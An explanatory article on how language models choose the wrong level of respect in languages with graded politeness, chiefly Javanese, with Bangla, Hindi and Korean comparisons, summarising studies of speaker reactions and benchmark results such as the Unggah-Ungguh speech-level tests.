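# When Language Models Use the Wrong Level of Respect in Javanese, Bangla and Other Languages with Graded Politeness

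## How Javanese and similar languages grade respect

Honorifics are words or grammatical forms that mark respect for the person being addressed or mentioned. English has a few, such as "sir" and "Your Honour", but its grammar doesn't require different forms for a boss and a child. In Javanese, Bangla, Korean and many other languages, speakers must choose a level of respect in nearly every sentence, because everyday words such as "you" and "eat" change with the standing of the people involved. A wrong choice can insult someone or sound stiff and strange. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and much machine translation, often use the wrong forms when writing in these languages.

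Javanese has one of the most elaborate systems of this kind. Its speakers live mainly in central and eastern Java, in Indonesia, and most of them also speak Indonesian, the national language, which has no comparable levels. The Javanese levels took shape under the Mataram sultanate from the 17th century (Old Javanese had none), and the etiquette of using them is called *unggah-ungguh*. In *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025) gave that name to a collection of 4,024 sentences, each labelled with its level. Most of the sentences come from a printed dictionary of Javanese etiquette. The collection is a test for language models and also a good source of worked examples.

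### Respect for the listener and respect for the person mentioned

Linguists distinguish two kinds of respect that an English speaker would probably lump together as "being polite". Addressee respect depends on who is listening, so a Javanese speaker can word "the soup is hot" casually or politely even though the sentence mentions no one. Referent respect depends on who the sentence is about, regardless of who is listening.

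Javanese marks respect for the listener separately from respect for the person being talked about. This distinction is harder to see in many European languages because one word can express both the respect and the person it is for. French *vous*, for example, refers to the listener and also shows the listener respect. In one of the conversation scenarios that Farhansyah and colleagues wrote, someone asks a friend of equal standing what the friend's father ate today. The grammar is casual because the listener is a friend, but the verb is respectful because it describes what the father did. If the listener were a teacher, the same question would need polite grammar as well as the respectful verb.

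Often the listener and the person mentioned are the same, as in "would you like to eat?". This is the case much of the time for chatbots, since they talk to users about the users' own affairs. Both kinds of respect then apply to one person, but Javanese still expresses them with different parts of the sentence, so a writer can get one right and the other wrong.

### The four Javanese levels

A speech level is a named variety of Javanese that is tied to a kind of situation or relationship and has its own vocabulary and affixes (prefixes and suffixes). The modern scheme that Farhansyah and colleagues follow has four levels, which draw on three kinds of words. Ngoko words are plain, krama words are polite towards the listener, and krama inggil words honour the person they refer to. Affixes come in the same three kinds.

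| Level | Typical use | Affixes allowed | Words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | Equals, intimates, people of lower standing | Ngoko | Ngoko |
| Ngoko alus | Informal talk with some respect added | Ngoko, krama inggil | Ngoko, krama inggil |
| Krama | Strangers and people of higher standing | Krama | Krama, ngoko |
| Krama alus | People of much higher standing, very formal occasions | Krama, krama inggil | Krama, krama inggil, ngoko |

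Ngoko words appear at every level, even the most respectful, because many words have only one form. Miyake, in *I love our language, but I prefer not to speak it*, found that 88 percent of the body terms in a Javanese school textbook had the same form in ngoko and in ordinary krama. "Hand", for instance, is *tangan* in both, with *asta* as the krama inggil word. A ngoko word in a krama sentence is therefore an error only where a politer word exists and the situation calls for it.

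Affixes are a better guide because both krama levels in the table exclude ngoko affixes, and both ngoko levels exclude krama ones. For example, "served" (as of drinks) is *diladekake* with ngoko affixes and *dipunladosaken* with krama affixes.

Ngoko alus also skips a stock. It takes krama inggil words for the person honoured but no krama words, so a writer cannot produce it by sprinkling ordinary polite vocabulary over a casual sentence. (Real speakers are less tidy. Miyake reports that more than half of Javanese aged 25 to 35 speak to their parents in a hybrid of ngoko with krama words, which the table would rule out. The four-level scheme is a prescriptive one, and dialects differ in how much of it they use.)

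### One sentence at all four levels

In an example sentence from the Unggah-Ungguh collection, a young woman, Mbak Srini (*mbak* is a title, literally "older sister"), eats pecel, a dish of vegetables in peanut sauce, off a folded leaf called a pincuk. The sentence is *Mbak Srini mangan pecel ajange pincuk* in ngoko and *Mbak Srini dhahar pecel ambengipun pincuk* in krama alus, at the other end of the scale. The table lists the parts that differ between levels.

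| Level | "Eats" | What she eats from | Suffix on that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | *mangan* | *ajang* | *-e* |
| Ngoko alus | *dhahar* | *ambeng* | *-e* |
| Krama | *nedha* | *ajang* | *-ipun* |
| Krama alus | *dhahar* | *ambeng* | *-ipun* |

The words for her name, the food and the leaf are the same in every version. The only words that change are the verb "eat" and the word for the thing she eats from, which carries a suffix meaning roughly "its" or "the".

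When the sentence changes from ngoko to ngoko alus, *mangan* becomes *dhahar* and *ajang* becomes *ambeng*. Both new words honour Srini, because she is the one eating and the plate is hers. The suffix *-e* stays the same because the speaker is still talking casually to the listener.

Changing the sentence from ngoko to krama instead replaces *mangan* with *nedha*, a polite word that doesn't specifically honor Srini, and *-e* with *-ipun*. The word for the plate is still *ajang*. This shows respect to the listener but none to Srini beyond her title.

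Krama alus combines the two, using *dhahar* and *ambeng* to show respect for Srini and *-ipun* to show respect for the listener. It differs from the ngoko alus sentence only in one suffix, with *ambengipun* in place of *ambenge*. Someone skimming for polite-looking words would see *dhahar* in both sentences and might well judge them equally respectful, even though the ngoko alus sentence addresses the listener as an intimate.

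In the Srini sentences, the four levels look more like a grid than the usual ladder from casual to refined, though the ladder is fine for many purposes. The choice between ngoko and krama depends on the listener, and the addition of krama inggil words depends on the person mentioned. A writer can pick ngoko or krama as the base, then replace each noun, pronoun and verb that concerns an honoured person with its krama inggil equivalent wherever one exists.

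The same steps apply when the listener is also the person mentioned. Another set in the collection gives the command "bring that orange". In ngoko it is *Nggawaa jeruk kuwi!* Ngoko alus, *Panjenengan ngampil jeruk kuwi!*, adds the honoured "you" and the honouring verb but keeps the plain *jeruk*. Krama gives *Sampeyan mbekta jeram menika!* and krama alus *Panjenengan ngampil jeram menika!* *Jeruk* becomes *jeram* and *kuwi* ("that") becomes *menika* only because of who is listening.

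### Why speakers do not honour themselves

Speakers should not apply krama inggil words to themselves. This restriction matters a good deal for a chatbot, which has to talk about itself as well as the user.

*Dhahar* means "eat" and also indicates that the eater ranks above the speaker by some margin. Speakers cannot outrank themselves, so using the word for one's own eating is not courteous, and a listener will hear it as a claim to rank. As an exception, a person of high standing who answers an inferior in ngoko can say *aku kersa dhahar*, "I want to eat", to express superiority. Among equals, a polite speaker who is asked *Bapak kersa dhahar?* ("Does father want to eat?", said to a respected man) answers *Inggih, kula badhe nedha*, using *nedha* for "eat" because repeating *dhahar* would be a blunder.

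Speakers have a smaller set of humble words for themselves, called krama andhap. *Pronouns*, a chapter of an online Javanese course, lists the krama inggil form *panjenengan* as the most respectful word for "you" and the humble *adalem* or *dalem* as the most respectful word for "I". The affix examples from Farhansyah and colleagues show the same pattern with the verb "take". At the most formal grade, *panjenengan pundhut* refers to what the listener takes and uses a special honouring verb, while *adalem pendhet* refers to what the speaker takes and combines the humble pronoun with an ordinary krama verb.

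Native speakers also get this wrong. In September 2018 Miyake asked 26 people in Yogyakarta, one of the two old court cities, to turn the ngoko sentence "I give this money to you" into high Javanese. Only two used the prescribed verb, *nyaosi*, which is for giving something to a superior. Half wrote *paringi* or its variant *maringi*, but *paringi* is for when a superior gives something. In the Unggah-Ungguh sentences it goes with *panjenengan*, when the honoured listener gives a signal. These respondents were trying to use the most respectful word they knew, but they honoured themselves with it. Only two people, both in their sixties and living near the court, got the entire sentence right.

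Twenty-six people's translations of one written sentence are weak evidence about Javanese speakers in general, but they are enough to cast doubt on the assumption that any native speaker can check a model's krama. The sentence is also fairly ordinary, since an assistant needs the same verb when it offers to "give you an example."

### Different authorities count differently

Descriptions of Javanese differ on how many levels it has. According to Miyake, some people count as many as eight, while Javanese schools teach three. Other descriptions list ten because they treat every habitual mixture of word stocks as a separate style. Many descriptions, though not the four-level scheme, include madya, a middle level between ngoko and krama. Miyake associates madya with markets, and it also suits strangers in the street who want to be neither too formal nor too familiar.

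The names are also used inconsistently, which is perhaps the bigger problem for anyone writing instructions for a model or for human reviewers. In the four-level scheme, krama inggil is a set of words. Miyake, like many Javanese, uses the same name for a level, and Farhansyah and colleagues would call the "Krama Inggil" sentence in the money exercise krama alus. Two reviewers could agree about every word in a sentence and still disagree about whether it "is krama inggil". An example sentence next to each label avoids most of this confusion.

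### Sundanese, Madurese, Bangla and Korean

Sundanese, the main language of western Java, and Madurese grade respect in a similar way to neighbouring Javanese. For *LORAXBENCH*, a set of tests for 20 languages of Indonesia, Aji and Cohn (2025) had professional translators produce the same material in a formal and a casual register of each of the three languages. The formal and casual registers were krama and ngoko for Javanese, *lemes* and *loma* for Sundanese, and *engghi-ethen* and *enja'-iya* for Madurese. "Want" in Sundanese, for example, is *badé* in lemes and *arék* in loma. Sundanese has six registers, but few people command all of them, and Aji and Cohn judged that two per language would cover most ordinary use.

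The parallel translations also give a rough measure of how much the registers differ. In the Javanese material, 2,130 of the 3,621 distinct words in the krama version, or about 59 percent, also occur in the ngoko version. The share is about 71 percent for Sundanese and 50 percent for Madurese. Some of the difference probably comes from the translators' preferences. In one sentence, for example, the krama version has *perang* ("war") where the ngoko version has *tarung* ("fight"), which looks like a choice of synonym. But even words as common as "after" and "people" differ between the two Javanese versions, so a model that has learned casual Javanese well has not necessarily learned polite Javanese.

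Bangla, the language of Bangladesh and of West Bengal in India, marks respect mainly through the word for "you". *Apni* is the most respectful, *tumi* is familiar, and *tui* is the most intimate. The verb agrees with the pronoun, so "you go" is *apni jan*, *tumi jao* or *tui jas*. Bangla requires far less memorisation than Javanese, but a model that can form all three correctly can still pick the wrong one for the relationship.

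Korean marks respect largely at the end of the verb. Grammars list seven speech levels, each with its own endings that show how much respect the speaker gives the listener. Some levels have nearly vanished, and one survives mainly in historical dramas and religious speech. Separate markers show respect for the person mentioned, and combining the seven levels with honorific and plain forms gives fourteen possibilities. As in ngoko alus, a Korean speaker can be casual with the listener while respecting the person mentioned, and a single verb can show both. To tell a close friend that Grandmother has arrived, the speaker puts an honorific marker for Grandmother inside the verb and finishes it with a casual ending for the friend.

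### What makes Javanese a low-resource language

A low-resource language has little usable text and few tests for building models, however many people speak it. Javanese is low-resource despite its many speakers. A common estimate from 2015 is 68 million native speakers, Aji and Cohn use a figure of 91 million, and Farhansyah and colleagues put it at over 98 million. Miyake gives 95.22 million, but that is the size of the ethnic group, and not every Javanese family speaks Javanese at home. By any of these counts, Javanese has more speakers than most national languages of Europe.

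Javanese text is scarce, especially polite text. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text, with a small adjustment to its internal numbers after each prediction. It therefore tends to produce the forms that are frequent in that text, and it learns rare forms poorly.

Farhansyah and colleagues counted the entries at each speech level in nine existing Javanese collections. Of the 37,335 entries from the Javanese Wikipedia, 89 percent were ngoko, 6 percent were krama and fewer than 2 percent were krama alus. A collection for language identification, with 44,109 entries, was 96 percent ngoko and only 0.11 percent krama alus, or about fifty sentences. The largest collection, made for speech recognition, had a larger share of krama, roughly 19 percent of some 185,000 entries. Only one of the nine was mostly krama, with just 1,000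 entries.

These are public research collections. The developers of the big commercial models do not publish their training data, so the proportions there could differ, though a large difference would be surprising. Aji and Cohn give a plausible reason for the imbalance. Ngoko is the everyday variety and people write it down, while krama is used in particular situations and appears less often in text. Much krama is spoken face to face and never written down.

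### Errors in two directions

Aji and Cohn note that using the wrong register may seem "impolite or awkward", and these adjectives match two kinds of error fairly well.

An under-politeness error is a form that shows less respect than the relationship calls for, such as addressing an elderly stranger as *kowe*, the ngoko "you". Most of these errors affect only some of the words in a sentence. For example, Farhansyah and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite a casual remark about the listener's nice-smelling hair in krama alus. The model used the respectful *panjenengan* for "your" and a polite word for "what", but it kept the plain *rambut* for "hair" where the reference answer has *rikma*, *nganggo* for "use" instead of *ngagem*, and the casual ending *-e* on the word for "smell".

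An over-politeness error is a form more formal or distant than the relationship calls for. A Bangla speaker whose close friend suddenly switches from *tumi* to *apni* may wonder what has gone wrong between them. The tested models tend to show too little respect in Javanese and too much in Bangla, so a correction that just makes a model more polite would help in Javanese but do harm in Bangla.

Choosing the more respectful word is not always safe in Javanese. A model that says *kula paringi* for "I give" places itself above the user by using too exalted a verb for its own action. This is an under-politeness error, even though the verb alone looks excessively polite. A sentence can also be too polite toward one person and not polite enough toward another, for instance when it addresses a close friend in full krama but uses a plain verb for the friend's grandmother.

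## Identifying who is harmed by the wrong level of respect

A model that uses the wrong level of respect may offend its user or harm someone else, depending on the task. The error affects different people when a chatbot drafts a letter, translates a message, describes another person or helps a pupil with homework. The table groups the harms by who bears them, with an invented example of each.

| Who bears the harm | Example | Will that person notice? |
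|---|---|---|
| A user whom the model addresses too casually | A health chatbot calls a 70-year-old woman *kowe* | Almost certainly |
| A user who sends the model's text to someone else | A student's message to a retired teacher uses *paringi* for the student's own giving | Perhaps only when the teacher turns cold |
| A person whom the text describes | A Hindi staff page has honorific verbs for the male doctors and plain ones for a female doctor | Only if she reads the page |
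| A user whom the model keeps at a distance | A study app that has called a teenager *tumi* for weeks switches to *apni* | Yes, though few would complain |
| A learner | A pupil copies *dhahar* for "I eat" from a practice dialogue | Probably not for years |

Papers that test models tend to assume such harms. Farhansyah and colleagues, citing an earlier work, write that correct honorifics foster trust and likability. In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn that omitting an honorific for a respected figure could bring public backlash. Neither team measured anyone's reaction. Better evidence comes from research on how people offend each other and from a few experiments with chatbots in other languages.

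### What Javanese speakers count as impolite

For *Impoliteness in Javanese*, Wijayanto (2025) interviewed 158 native Javanese speakers in Surakarta, an old court city like Yogyakarta. They came from a range of professions, and all had lived in the city for more than 15 years. In interviews of 20 to 25 minutes, they described times when someone had been impolite to them, what that person said and did, and how they felt about it.

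Breaches of honorifics were the largest of the seven themes, with 142 of 294 entries. The next largest, with 42, was behaviour that didn't suit the setting, such as taking a loud phone call in a neighbourhood meeting. Not all 142 are mistakes a text chatbot could make, because the theme also includes tone of voice, gesture and badly chosen topics. One teacher complained that a pupil answered with the correct krama word for "yes", *nggih*, but in a raised voice that made it sound half-hearted.

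Two of the incidents resemble what a chatbot might do. In one, an elderly man was gardening when a stranger asked him for directions in ngoko, without saying *nuwun sewu* ("excuse me"). The man wondered whether the stranger had failed to notice his age or had taken him for a labourer because of his dirty clothes. The low rank implied by the ngoko seems to have bothered him as much as the missing courtesy.

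In the other incident, a woman at a fruit shop politely remarked to the seller on how busy it was. He smiled and answered *ora kok, biasa ae* ("not really, just as usual"). Playing down a compliment is good Javanese manners, but he did it in ngoko. She thought he was being too familiar, felt irritated and left without buying anything. She doesn't seem to have told him what was wrong, so he may never have learned why he lost the sale. Developers often give assistants a warm, chatty manner, and an assistant that uses ngoko to sound warm in Javanese repeats the seller's mistake.

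Wijayanto classes both as unintentional breaches, which come from not knowing the norms or not applying them. These can still offend, since the listener can only guess at the speaker's intentions. People also use ngoko with deliberate hostility, switching to it in heated quarrels whatever their relative standing, which lets them trade insults as equals. An elder who is unexpectedly addressed in ngoko could therefore take it as hostile.

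The study relies on participants' memories, covers one unusually traditional city and doesn't compare age groups. Because participants were asked about impoliteness, they had little reason to mention excessive politeness, or casual speech that hadn't bothered them. Recordings can capture such casual speech. Sumekto, Ghozali and colleagues (2022), in *Javanese Politeness Experience as Depicted in Its Speech Levels*, recorded twelve people at Beringharjo market in Yogyakarta, including vendors, shoppers, a security guard and a parking attendant. Most of the women spoke krama, but most of the men spoke ngoko, apparently without trouble. The sample is very small and the paper's counts for the women don't add up, but ngoko in public clearly doesn't always offend.

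### Whether people forgive a machine

A sceptic could reply that nobody expects manners from software. Javanese speakers do make allowances for people who can't be expected to know better. They often forgive young people who slip up, whom they call *durung njawa* (not yet fully Javanese), and they treat outsiders similarly. One of Wijayanto's interviewees met a stranger in a railway station who spoke ngoko and seemed to be repeating things he had heard. The interviewee found this impolite, but decided that the man probably wasn't Javanese and let it go. There would seem to be good reason to excuse a language model in the same way, since it learned by imitating what other people wrote.

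*Understandable Robots* (2022) gives the sceptic some experimental support. People's average trust rating for a robot was 4.70 when it behaved correctly and 1.92 when it made mistakes, but whether it was polite made no significant difference to trust, enjoyment or satisfaction. This may well not hold for Javanese chatbots, because a robot can leave out courtesies and still seem neutral, whereas almost any Javanese sentence to an elder shows either respect or a lack of it. If it did hold, developers could concentrate on wrong answers and leave honorifics for later.

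The allowance for outsiders also depends on whether the speaker sounds like one. The elderly gardener had heard the stranger talking fluent Javanese with a friend, which made the ngoko harder to excuse. Wijayanto counts this as a case of a native speaker being forgiven, but the gardener's remark that people these days behave strangely sounds more like resignation. Models that write smooth, idiomatic ngoko are more like this stranger than the one in the station, and their use of it becomes harder to excuse as they become more fluent.

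The best direct evidence on how machines should address people comes from a Swiss study, *The Terms of “You(s)”* (Ollier, Nißen and von Wangenheim, 2022), in which 284 people clicked through the start of a conversation with Mia, a health insurer's prototype chatbot. Only the words for "you" varied. The 136 French speakers saw the informal *tu* or the formal *vous*, and the 148 German speakers saw *du* or *Sie*. All the participants then rated Mia on eleven measures, including trust, usefulness and how likely they were to recommend it.

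Among the German speakers, older users reacted worse to *du*, especially men. Among men addressed as *du*, willingness to recommend Mia fell by about 0.07 points on a ten-point scale with each year of age, so a 65-year-old would be expected to score it nearly three points below a 25-year-old. Older men addressed as *du* were also less willing to discuss their health openly and cooperate with Mia, so *du* can hinder a health service as well as offend its users. With *Sie*, age made little difference.

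The French speakers' results were less consistent. *Tu* did better with younger women and older men, and *vous* with younger men and older women. Dividing participants by language, pronoun and gender left only about 35 people in each group, and the difference between *du* and *Sie* among German-speaking men was not among those that stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This evidence is too weak to set a policy for older French-speaking men. But the combined effect of pronoun, language, age and gender was significant for nine of the eleven measures, which makes it unlikely that users ignore how a machine addresses them. Their stated preferences didn't vary with age, so a survey asking which pronoun people want could miss the problem.

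The Swiss test was also mild, since German speakers readily use *du* with acquaintances and even strangers. Calling an elderly stranger *kowe* is much worse. According to a passage on chatbot reviews in *From Paper to Card* (2024), users reacted more strongly to open rudeness. They felt apprehensive or angry at chatbots that were rude, threatening or too personal too early, and soon stopped using them.

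People who are curt with a machine may still mind if it is impolite to them. *How do AI and human users interact?* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examines 200 calls to the automated voice agent of Korea Telecom, a phone company. The agent used honorifics for customers throughout and humble forms for itself. In 106 of the calls, the customer answered its opening with bare keywords. The company evidently didn't conclude that its agent could be equally curt. But the study can't show whether customers would mind a wrong level of respect, because the agent never used one.

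None of this evidence is from Javanese, and no published experiment appears to have tested how Javanese speakers react to an assistant that uses the wrong speech level. Even for speech between humans, *Perception and Processing of Address Terms* notes that researchers have given less attention to how an address form affects the person addressed.

Documented incidents are just as scarce. No English-language news report has surfaced of a chatbot insulting someone by using the wrong honorific, in Javanese or any other language. The closest is TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*, which concerns unexpected swearing in English. One person taking offence at a chatbot's wording is unlikely to make international news, and reports in Indonesian or Korean could easily go unnoticed abroad, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no incidents have happened.

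### Messages in the user's name

People may make allowances for a machine's mistakes, but that is little help to someone who sends a machine's text under their own name. Suppose a student drafts a message to a retired teacher in Indonesian, has a chatbot translate it into krama alus, and sends the result. The teacher doesn't know a model was involved, so if the message says *kula paringi* for "I give", the teacher sees a former student claiming the higher rank. A teenager might be excused as *durung njawa* ("not yet Javanese"), but a 40-year-old civil servant writing to a village elder or a senior official would not be, having had decades to learn and plenty of time to choose the words.

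The sender is unlikely to catch the mistake, because someone who needs a translator to write krama can't check the result. Miyake's translation exercise suggests that this is true of many native speakers too. The recipient may not point out the error either, because Javanese etiquette discourages open displays of annoyance. The student would then know only that the teacher had become distant. Some failures are more practical, such as a formal letter that the sender can't use.

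Nobody seems to have tested whether recipients judge a human sender more harshly than they judge a chatbot, so this reply to the sceptic rests on inference. The inference is fairly safe because recipients who don't know a model was involved can't blame it. Drafting and translation are therefore riskier uses than chat, even if a model makes errors at the same rate.

### People described with less respect than others

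Writers in Hindi and Bangla must choose between respectful and plain forms for the person they are writing about. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* in the respectful form and *vaha chikitsak hai* in the plain form. The English sentence doesn't mark this difference, so a human or machine translator has to decide how much respect to show the doctor.

Mukherjee and colleagues first examined how Wikipedia's editors choose between honorific and plain forms. They sampled just over 10,000 articles in each language, nearly all about people, with a few about gods, animals and fictional characters. GPT-4o labelled each article's opening paragraph as honorific or plain and recorded traits of its subject. Native speakers checked 100 articles per language, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 93 percent in Hindi but only 85 percent in Bangla, so the Bangla figures are less reliable.

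Honorifics appeared in 86.6 percent of the Bangla articles and 77.9 percent of the Hindi ones. In Hindi, about 82 percent of the articles on men used them, compared with 68 percent of those on women. The gap was much smaller in Bangla, at roughly 88 percent for men and 85 percent for women. Malala Yousafzai, the Pakistani education campaigner, gets honorifics in Bangla but plain forms in Hindi.

A regression separated the effect of each trait from the others. In the table, a positive number means the trait made honorifics more likely, and a negative number means less likely. The GPT-4o columns cover paragraphs that the model wrote directly in each language about named subjects.

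| Subject | Hindi Wikipedia | Hindi GPT-4o | Bangla Wikipedia | Bangla GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.45 | −0.31 | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| Female | −0.34 | −0.07 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Famous | 0.79 | 1.65 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Infamous | −0.81 | −1.11 | −0.65 | −0.46 |
| From the language's own culture | 0.05 | −0.44 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| From another culture | −0.39 | 0.44 | −0.17 | 0.01 |

Not every gap here is a harm. R. E. Dyer, the British officer associated with the Jallianwala Bagh massacre, gets no honorifics, and few readers would want him to have any. The trouble starts with living people whose reputation is in dispute. A Hindi news summary that drops the honorific for someone awaiting trial implies a verdict. (The Wikipedia figures for infamous subjects are also shakier than the rest, with only 83 such articles in Hindi and 130 in Bangla.)

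GPT-4o followed Wikipedia's pattern on reputation but not on gender or origin. In Hindi, it used respectful forms slightly more often for women and clearly more often for foreigners, whereas Wikipedia did the reverse. Five other models were given the same tests: small versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, and Krutrim-2, which was built for Indian languages. When the six models wrote directly in Hindi about named subjects, three favoured men and three favoured women. Qwen's gap in favour of men was wider than Wikipedia's. Deployers therefore can't assume that a model has absorbed the bias of a well-known source, and need to test the model they plan to use.

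The models also wrote paragraphs in English and translated them. The next table gives the percentage of paragraphs about named subjects that used honorifics. For comparison, the Wikipedia figures were 77.9 percent in Hindi and 86.6 percent in Bangla.

| Model | Hindi, written directly | Hindi, translated | Bangla, written directly | Bangla, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 56.1 | 85.3 | 48.8 |
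| Llama 3.1 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 99.6 | 49.8 |
| Gemma | 72.9 | 49.9 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 28.8 | 75.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 92.9 | 64.0 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| Krutrim-2 | 70.6 | 35.1 | 97.3 | 53.3 |

When translating into Hindi and Bangla, every model used honorifics far less often than Wikipedia does. Most of the models used them far more often when writing directly in either language than when translating, so they could produce the forms but often didn't restore them to a text that had passed through English. When translating text about invented characters into Hindi, five of the six models used honorifics clearly more often for foreigners than for locals. A translated hospital newsletter could therefore refer to a visiting American surgeon more respectfully than to an Indian one.

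Wikipedia is a rough basis for comparison. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the test subjects as culturally balanced, which Wikipedia's mix is not, and they give the number of subjects as 1,000 in some places and 10,000 in others. The contrast between direct writing and translation is more reliable, because each model worked from the same sets of traits in both. These are also older models, and newer ones may do better.

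There isn't always one correct form. Two native speakers of each language said which forms they would use for 100 of the Wikipedia subjects. They chose honorifics for 81 percent in Hindi and 91 percent in Bangla, but they disagreed with each other about some individuals. It is reasonable to expect a model to use the same level of respect for similar people, such as two doctors on the same staff page.

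### Users kept at a distance and learners who copy mistakes

Llama, Qwen and Krutrim-2 used honorifics for nearly everyone when they wrote directly in Bangla. Too much respect from a model seldom insults its user, but it can make the model seem distant. A German police department used to address its Facebook followers as *du*, until a provincial resolution required official police accounts to use *Sie*. *The Cross-Cultural Effects of Formal and Informal Pronominal Addressing in Webcare Conversations* reports that some followers approved and many were disappointed. In *Improving User Impression in Spoken Dialog System with Gradual Speech Form Control*, Kageyama, Chiba and colleagues (2018) tested a Japanese system that changed its form of speech a little with each use to suggest growing familiarity. Users' impressions of it improved.

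Nobody seems to have measured the cost of excess formality in Bangla, where it could be higher because a sudden *apni* can suggest a falling-out. The risk is greatest for products that depend on closeness, such as a companion app for lonely people. (Respectful pronouns don't guarantee a good fit in any case, as a model can also confuse Hindu and Muslim kinship terms.)

Learners have the least protection, because they take the model's sentences as examples to follow. A pupil who learns *dhahar* for "I eat" sees nothing wrong with it, because it is a real and very respectful word. The pupil's elders will probably forgive the mistake at first. They will be less forgiving later, when there may be fewer people around to correct it. Wijayanto cites studies in which young Javanese struggled to choose krama verbs and used ngoko to their teachers, and another in which even university students of Javanese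 had trouble with krama alus. No one knows how many learners pick up errors from chatbots. Finding out would require testing the same pupils before and after months of practice with one.

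## Testing whether a model knows the Javanese levels

A model can get a Javanese level wrong by misreading the level of a sentence, by lacking the vocabulary to write at a given level, or by picking the wrong level for the people involved even though it writes every level well. One overall score would not show which of these happened. The four tasks that Farhansyah and colleagues built around the Unggah-Ungguh sentences separate these errors fairly well, and anyone planning to deploy a model in Javanese can copy most of the procedure.

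| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Name the level | One Javanese sentence | One of the four labels |
| Change the level | A sentence, its level and a new level | The same sentence at the new level |
| Translate | A sentence in Indonesian or Javanese | A translation, at a stated level if into Javanese |
| Write a dialogue | Two roles and a situation | One line for each speaker, with no level stated |

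The tests covered seven models, all from 2024. Two were large commercial models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other five were much smaller models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Sailor2 (built for Southeast Asian languages) and two versions of SahabatAI, which the Indonesian technology company GoTo adapted from Llama and Gemma for Indonesian and local languages.

### Collecting sentences with known levels

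Farhansyah and colleagues scanned their dictionary of etiquette, ran text-recognition software on the pages, and had a native speaker correct the output against the printed pages. They took some other examples from textbooks. A second native speaker went through all 4,024 sentences, copied out the Indonesian translations and fixed 58 remaining errors. The collection has 1,419 sentences in ngoko, 590 in ngoko alus, 1,414 in krama and 601 in krama alus. Ngoko alus and krama alus, the two levels with krama inggil words, have fewer sentences, probably because a sentence that mentions nobody worth honouring needs only a ngoko and a krama version.

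The labels come from published reference works, which is an advantage because many native speakers are unsure of their krama. But the dictionary sentences average fewer than ten words and exist to illustrate the rules, whereas users' messages contain typing errors, Indonesian words and local vocabulary. The collection also does not account for dialects, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a user in Surabaya.

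The licence permits research but not commercial use, so a company may need to commission its own sentences. Aji and Cohn paid a vendor about $0.80 for each sentence translated and $0.30 for each one reviewed. At those rates, putting 250 Indonesian sentences into all four levels would cost around $1,100. New sentences would also reduce the risk of testing a model on its own training data, since the Unggah-Ungguh collection has been public since 2025 and newer models may have trained on it.

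### Naming the level

In the first task, the models had to answer with a number from 0 to 3. The zero-shot prompt listed the names of the four levels but gave no definitions or examples. The table compares the seven models with three simpler systems.

| System | Sentences labelled correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 28.4 |
| Sailor2 | 33.6 |
| Always answering "ngoko" | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 43.0 |
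| SahabatAI (from Gemma 2) | 47.5 |
| SahabatAI (from Llama 3) | 48.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 |
| Dictionary lookup | 88.4 |
| Javanese DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 95.7 |

Two of the models did worse than a program that answers "ngoko" every time. GPT-4o, the best of all the models, was right only slightly more than half the time, and its results varied widely from one level to another.

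| Level | Sentences at this level that GPT-4o recognised (%) | GPT-4o's uses of this label that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | 91.1 | 78.0 |
| Ngoko alus | 0 | 0 |
| Krama | 26.0 | 53.5 |
| Krama alus | 82.4 | 29.9 |

GPT-4o recognised none of the 590 ngoko alus sentences. It labelled 31 percent ngoko, 24 percent krama and 44 percent krama alus. It therefore mistook more than two thirds for some form of krama, as a reader might after seeing *dhahar* and ignoring the suffixes.

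Farhansyah and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards ngoko, which is true of most of the smaller ones but describes GPT-4o poorly. Sailor2's figures imply that it labelled nearly nine sentences in ten as ngoko. GPT-4o could usually tell plain ngoko from everything else, but it tended to label any sentence with polite words as krama alus, the most respectful level. The percentages in the table imply that it used this label about 1,650 times, when only 601 sentences were krama alus, and that it mislabelled more than half of the ordinary krama sentences this way. A deployer who used such a model to check drafts would pass too many of them as respectful enough.

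Some of this may be confusion over the names of the levels rather than ignorance of Javanese, since the prompt didn't say which scheme to follow. Anyone repeating the test should add a one-line definition and an example of each level to the prompt, and see whether recognition of ngoko alus improves.

### Why simple programs did better

The dictionary lookup uses no language model at all. It looks up each word of a sentence in a word list that marks words as ngoko or as one of the polite kinds, works out which kind is most common, and then adjusts the answer if the sentence contains krama inggil or ngoko words. (The published steps need care. As printed, they raise the level by one for a krama inggil word and then lower it by one for any ngoko word, which would turn most ngoko alus sentences back into ngoko. The program that scored 88.4 percent presumably works differently, so it is safer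 to run the released code than to retype the steps.)

Farhansyah and colleagues used a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that had already been trained on Javanese text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 80 percent of the labelled sentences and tested it on the remaining 20 percent, about 800 sentences. The split was random, which can make the test too easy, because the ngoko, ngoko alus and krama versions of a sentence may be in the training set while the krama alus version is in the test set. The team therefore ran a second check that kept all versions of a sentence in the same set, and DistilBERT still scored 93.1 percent.

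*Classification of Honorific Levels in Javanese* (Amin, Yuliawati and Alfina, 2025) reports a similar result for the simpler task of separating ngoko from krama. A related model achieved an F1 score of 95.3 percent on 979 hand-labelled sentences. F1 combines the two percentages in the GPT-4o table. It is a better measure than accuracy here because the set had about ten krama sentences for every ngoko one, so a program that always answered "krama" would have been right 91 percent of the time.

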